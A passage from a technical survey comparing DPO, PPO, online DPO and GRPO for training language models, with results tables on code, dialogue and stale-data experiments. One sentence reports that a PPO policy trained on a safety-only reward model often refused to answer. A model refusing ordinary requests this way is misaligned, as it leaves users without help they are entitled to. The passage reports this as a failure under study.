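Xu and colleagues reported the worst collapse in 2024. They trained Code Llama 34B, a model from 2023, on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The trained model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem. The researchers ran these on the example tests in the problem statement, then submitted ten of them to the hidden tests. These are the shares of problems solved:

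| Training | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterated DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

After one epoch of DPO, the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code.

The most obvious possible cause of the collapse is the source of the preference pairs. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, whereas PPO trained on programs the model had just written. As described earlier, training on responses the policy didn't write can produce large gradients and leave the policy's own mistakes uncorrected. A correct and an incorrect program for the same problem may also share much of their text, which makes likelihood displacement more likely. We can't tell from the pass rates alone which of these caused the collapse.

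An experiment on APPS, the other set of programming problems, supports the view that the mismatch matters. Xu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama with two reference models. With the fine-tuned model as the reference, DPO produced a model that solved 12.8% of the problems within five attempts. With the pretrained model as the reference, DPO's model solved only 0.24%, although the pretrained model itself could solve 24% of the introductory problems when shown a few examples. PPO reached 15.1% with the fine-tuned reference and 13.8% with the pretrained one, so only DPO collapsed when the reference was further from the dataset's programs. Beta mattered much less, since DPO's pass rate stayed between 12.0% and 12.6% for values from 0.05 to 0.2.

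Iterated DPO should reduce the mismatch, because the model writes programs for its own training pairs. Yet on APPS it left all three sizes of Code Llama below their starting scores. These are the shares of introductory problems solved within five attempts:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
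| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

These pairs may have been only partly on-policy. The researchers sampled five programs for each problem and labelled them by running the tests. If all five failed, the researchers used a correct program from the dataset as the preferred response. On the test set, the fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model produced a correct program within five attempts for only 39% of the introductory problems and 10% of the interview-level ones. If the training problems were about as hard, the dataset supplied the preferred program in most pairs. The model could then lower the DPO loss by learning to distinguish the dataset's programming style from its own. That would make its own programs less likely without teaching it to solve the problems.

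Xu and colleagues also gave PPO more chances to succeed. They trained it for 16 epochs on the programming tasks and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. For DPO, they tried several batch sizes but reported only one learning rate, $10^{-6}$, and they stopped after one epoch because the model was already getting worse. A lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint might have avoided the total collapse. In the over-optimisation study described earlier, most of the largest model's weakly constrained runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch.

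The experiment is also old, and its result does not hold for programming in general. DPO raised the LiveCodeBench score of Olmo 3's reasoning model by six points in 2025.

### PPO's failures in the same study

PPO did well on these tasks only after Xu and colleagues had found the right settings. They started from a baseline with a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn. The CodeContests columns, apparently for the validation problems, give the share solved within 10 and within 1,000 attempts:

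| | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests, 10 | CodeContests, 1,000 | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 12.0% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 0.706 |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 0.716 |
| With larger batches too | 42.3% | 7.5% | 5.1% | 19.6% | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference too | 44.4% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 21.4% | 0.718 |

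Baseline PPO cut the model's ability on APPS by more than half at both levels shown. With baseline PPO, the model solved more CodeContests problems in 10 attempts but fewer in 1,000, which suggests that it was producing a narrower range of programs.

Normalising the advantages over each batch brought the introductory score almost back to its starting value. A program that passes all its tests gets a reward of 10, and any other program gets 0. If a tenth of the programs pass and the value model predicts zero for all of them, the normalised advantages are 3 for a pass and −0.33 for a failure. Without normalisation they would be 10 and 0, so the update would not penalise failed programs.

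Larger batches help because correct programs are rare on hard problems. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains no correct program 53% of the time, so the policy has no correct example to learn from. A batch of 512, the researchers' usual size, has this problem less than 1% of the time.

On dialogue, by contrast, baseline PPO scored nearly as well as the final version. The settings that ruined a programming run were adequate here, where nearly every response gets an informative reward. This fits the earlier evidence that gradient noise matters more for long reasoning tasks than for short conversations.

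On dialogue, PPO's reward varied more with the KL penalty than DPO's did with beta. PPO's reward stayed between 0.705 and 0.720 as the penalty rose from 0 to 0.1, but fell to 0.629 at 0.2. DPO's varied only between 0.597 and 0.611 over beta values from 0.05 to 0.2. PPO still scored higher at its worst setting than DPO did at its best. On SafeRLHF, PPO failed when the researchers removed every pair whose two responses had the same safety label. The reward model then learned only about safety, and the policy often refused to answer.

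DPO and PPO were both stable in the dialogue results but reached different final scores. DPO raised the reward from 0.532 to 0.611, iterated DPO to 0.678 and PPO to 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. Human judges preferred PPO's on 45 and DPO's on 29. A gap of this size on 100 prompts could be partly due to chance.

### What later comparisons held equal

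Three other studies from 2024 removed some of the differences between the methods. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* gave both methods the same preference labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the loss the same and changed only where the responses came from. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the same reward model to train with PPO, RLOO and online DPO. In online DPO, the policy writes two responses to each prompt and the reward model labels one as preferred.

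| | Xu and colleagues, CodeContests | *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Tang and colleagues | Noukhovitch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Different: dataset's programs for DPO, model's own for PPO | Different: fixed for DPO, model's own for PPO | Different by design: fixed or model's own | Same source: model's own for all methods |
| Reward signal | Test results for both | Same labels, through a reward model for PPO | Same labels, through a preference model for the online runs | Same reward model |
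| Tuning | Batch size for DPO; best checkpoint of 16 epochs for PPO | Searches for both | Sweep for offline runs only | Same batch size and number of steps |
| Compute | Much more for PPO | Much more for PPO | More for online runs | Same number of updates, but two responses per prompt for online DPO |
| Results given | One score per setting | One score per dataset | Many checkpoints pooled | One result per level of staleness |

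None of these designs is fair in every respect. Equal compute would be especially hard to arrange because PPO has to generate text throughout training. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, generation took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

### DPO and PPO with the same preference labels

The comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* is the closest to a direct test. The team started from Tülu 2 13B after supervised fine-tuning, which averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks, and trained it with each method on five preference datasets. All but the smallest dataset had about 61,000 pairs. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs that DPO used:

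| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. It did better on coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), while DPO did better on truthfulness (2.5). The paper also reports a score of 61.7 for the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback, half a point below the score in the table. The average gap between PPO and DPO is little larger than this difference, so PPO's lead on all five datasets is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

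No run in the table collapsed, but training on Chatbot Arena data left both the DPO and PPO models worse than the model they started from. The safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, about twice the drop with PPO, which scored 79.4. Both methods learned the preferences in the data, and the team suggests that the volunteers who supplied them tended to favour more toxic answers.

The table of finished models leaves out the runs that failed during tuning. The team tried three values of beta and three learning rates for DPO, and four KL penalties, different batch sizes and up to three epochs for PPO. Training PPO for more than one epoch brought no improvement and occasionally caused a total collapse. Making several passes over each batch of responses also destabilised training, so they settled on one pass per batch and one epoch. The published PPO scores therefore come from safe settings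 and don't measure how often training fails during tuning.

They met another failure when they tried to speed up PPO by generating responses to 512 prompts at a time and training on them in eight groups of 64. Their code computed the log-probabilities and the value model's predictions only once, before the first group. By the later groups the policy had changed, and training became severely unstable because the value model was not learning fast enough to give reliable advantages. Recomputing these quantities before each update solved the problem. With this fix, the faster setup cut training time from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the average score by only 0.6 points.

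PPO can also fail because of the prompts it trains on. The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which averaged 61.3 after supervised fine-tuning. DPO raised this to 64.1, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 65.8. When they added more mathematics and programming prompts to PPO's training, the average fell to 58.9. The reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6, even though the new mixture was designed to improve reasoning. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the same change had caused a drop of only 0.4 points. DPO avoids this failure because it trains only on prompts with labelled responses, but this also means it can't learn from unlabelled prompts.

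### Fixed responses or fresh ones

DPO and PPO differ in both their losses and their data, so a direct comparison can't show which difference matters. Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by using the IPO loss in every run. Their offline runs trained on a fixed set of labelled responses. In their online runs, the current policy generated the responses, and a preference model trained on the same fixed labels labelled them. A separate "golden" preference model then scored the finished policies.

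Both the online and offline runs over-optimised, with quality rising and then falling as the policy moved away from its starting point. At the same KL divergence, the online runs generally did better, and their peak quality was higher on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena data. Extra tuning can't explain the online runs' advantage, because the researchers used one fixed configuration for them but tried a range of settings for the offline runs and pooled the results.

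When they looked for the cause, neither the diversity nor the absolute quality of the fixed responses explained the gap convincingly. The gap also remained with a larger policy and with a loss that didn't contrast two responses. Generating the fixed dataset from a policy close to the starting one did help, and it makes the offline run resemble the first stage of an online run. The offline policies picked the preferred response in a pair more accurately than the online ones but wrote worse responses, in line with the earlier finding that ranking accuracy and answer quality can diverge.

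This is strong evidence that much of PPO's usual advantage comes from training the model on its own responses, not from the PPO loss. It is weaker evidence about collapse, and the size of the effect may differ for DPO, whose loss has no finite target when all the labels agree.

In theory, too, no method is always best. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* considers reward models and policies that can't represent the truth exactly. With perfect optimisation, RLHF, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on which is too limited, the reward model or the policy. With finite data, RLHF can have an advantage when the reward depends on only a few features, because it can recover that reward from far fewer comparisons than DPO.

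### How much staleness each method tolerates

Large training runs often generate text on one set of processors while updating the model on another. This saves time, but the model has already changed by the time it trains on a response. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the effect of this delay on Reddit summaries with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They generated enough responses for $N$ updates at a time, so the first update used fresh responses and the last used responses from a policy $N-1$ updates old. A separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the summaries in place of human judges.

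PPO did best of all when $N$ was 1. Its win rate was nearly the same at $N=2$ but declined as $N$ rose further. RLOO also lost much of its performance. Online DPO kept much more, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned reasonably well.

The stale PPO runs failed to learn, but they did not collapse. Older responses slowed PPO's movement away from the starting model, but its win rate at any given distance was about the same regardless of staleness.

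A policy-gradient update depends on who wrote the response, which explains part of the difference. To use an older response without bias, the update must multiply its contribution by an importance weight: the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. If each token of a 400-token response has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 53. Suppose the other 63 responses in a batch have weights of 1. The effective sample size,

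$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is then less than 5, so the batch of 64 is about as informative as five equally weighted responses. PPO avoids such extreme weights by using a separate clipped ratio for each token, at the cost of some bias.

DPO needs no importance weight. Its loss measures how well the policy's ranking of two responses matches the label, and that comparison makes sense regardless of who or what wrote them. Old responses may still be less useful to learn from, but they can't multiply a pair's influence by 53.

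Online DPO also had two responses per prompt, while PPO and RLOO had one. To check whether this explained its tolerance of stale data, Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled two responses and fine-tuned on the better one. That method performed worse on stale data, so they suggest that the tolerance comes from the contrast between the two responses. They also found that online DPO tolerates staleness better with larger policies. With 2.8 billion parameters, even its worst result at $N=64$ was close to the best. They compared it with PPO and RLOO only at the smallest size, so the gap between methods may differ in larger models.

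Later work on GRPO suggests that policy-gradient methods can tolerate more staleness than this. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on responses from a policy refreshed only every ten iterations, with no loss of overall performance. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested a system that sends each new version of the model to the generators while they are still writing, and found that a maximum lag of eight updates worked best.

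*Stable Asynchrony* reports that when responses are more stale, a few with very large importance weights come to dominate GRPO's updates, and that a falling effective sample size reliably predicts the rise in gradient variance. Its remedy lowers the learning rate whenever the effective sample size drops and adds a baseline designed for old responses. With these changes, training on mathematics and reasoning stayed stable up to 128 steps off-policy. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO's design adds to the staleness, because each update has to wait for the slowest response in a group while the others go stale.

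Online DPO may therefore have lost its lead to methods built for old data. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* reports that its new objective trained faster and performed better than online DPO and a variant of GRPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that another method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples. Both results come from the papers that introduced the methods. Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still lists keeping training stable among the main difficulties of asynchronous systems.

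### Newer comparisons that include GRPO

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives scores for DPO, PPO, GRPO and other methods on the same small models. These are averages over eight categories, which include mathematics, coding and writing:

| Method | SmolLM-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.84 | 6.33 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 |
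| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 |

PPO scored slightly higher than DPO on one model and slightly lower on the other. None of the three main methods moved the average by more than 0.15 points, so these scores don't suggest that any of them is more prone to collapse. They are also weak evidence of equal stability, since a method that barely changes a model has little chance to damage it. ORPO collapsed in every category on Llama but scored the same as DPO on SmolLM, so one successful run with a preference method doesn't guarantee that it will work on another model of the same size.

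*StatLLaMA* (2026) switched from GRPO to DPO when training a language model specialised in statistics, because it found GRPO too unstable and complex for its purposes. It had tried GRPO in three configurations, varying the size of the LoRA update and the mix of statistics questions and GSM8K mathematics problems. GRPO was highly sensitive to these choices and often improved one ability at the expense of another. DPO gave a better balance across three benchmarks.

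Their experience shows why a small team might choose DPO, but it is not a controlled comparison because the methods used different data. GRPO trained on questions with rewards, while DPO trained on preference pairs. The team also tried only three configurations of a method it found so sensitive. PPO would have looked just as unsuitable for programming if Xu and colleagues had stopped at their baseline.

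### Where developers still use DPO

Developers now often use DPO as one of several training stages. The StatLLaMA team ran it after supervised fine-tuning and before a final round of fine-tuning on particular tasks. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams ran it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In this second arrangement, DPO is used for preferences that are hard to check automatically, and mathematics and programming are taught partly through reinforcement learning, which learns from the model's own attempts.

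Developers have also modified DPO. The Tülu 3 team divided each log-ratio by the response's length, and others replace the fixed dataset with new preference pairs. Noukhovitch and colleagues give Llama 3.1 as an example of training in rounds, in which developers repeatedly generate and label a large batch of responses. This corresponds to a high $N$ in their experiments, where online DPO had its clearest advantage over PPO.
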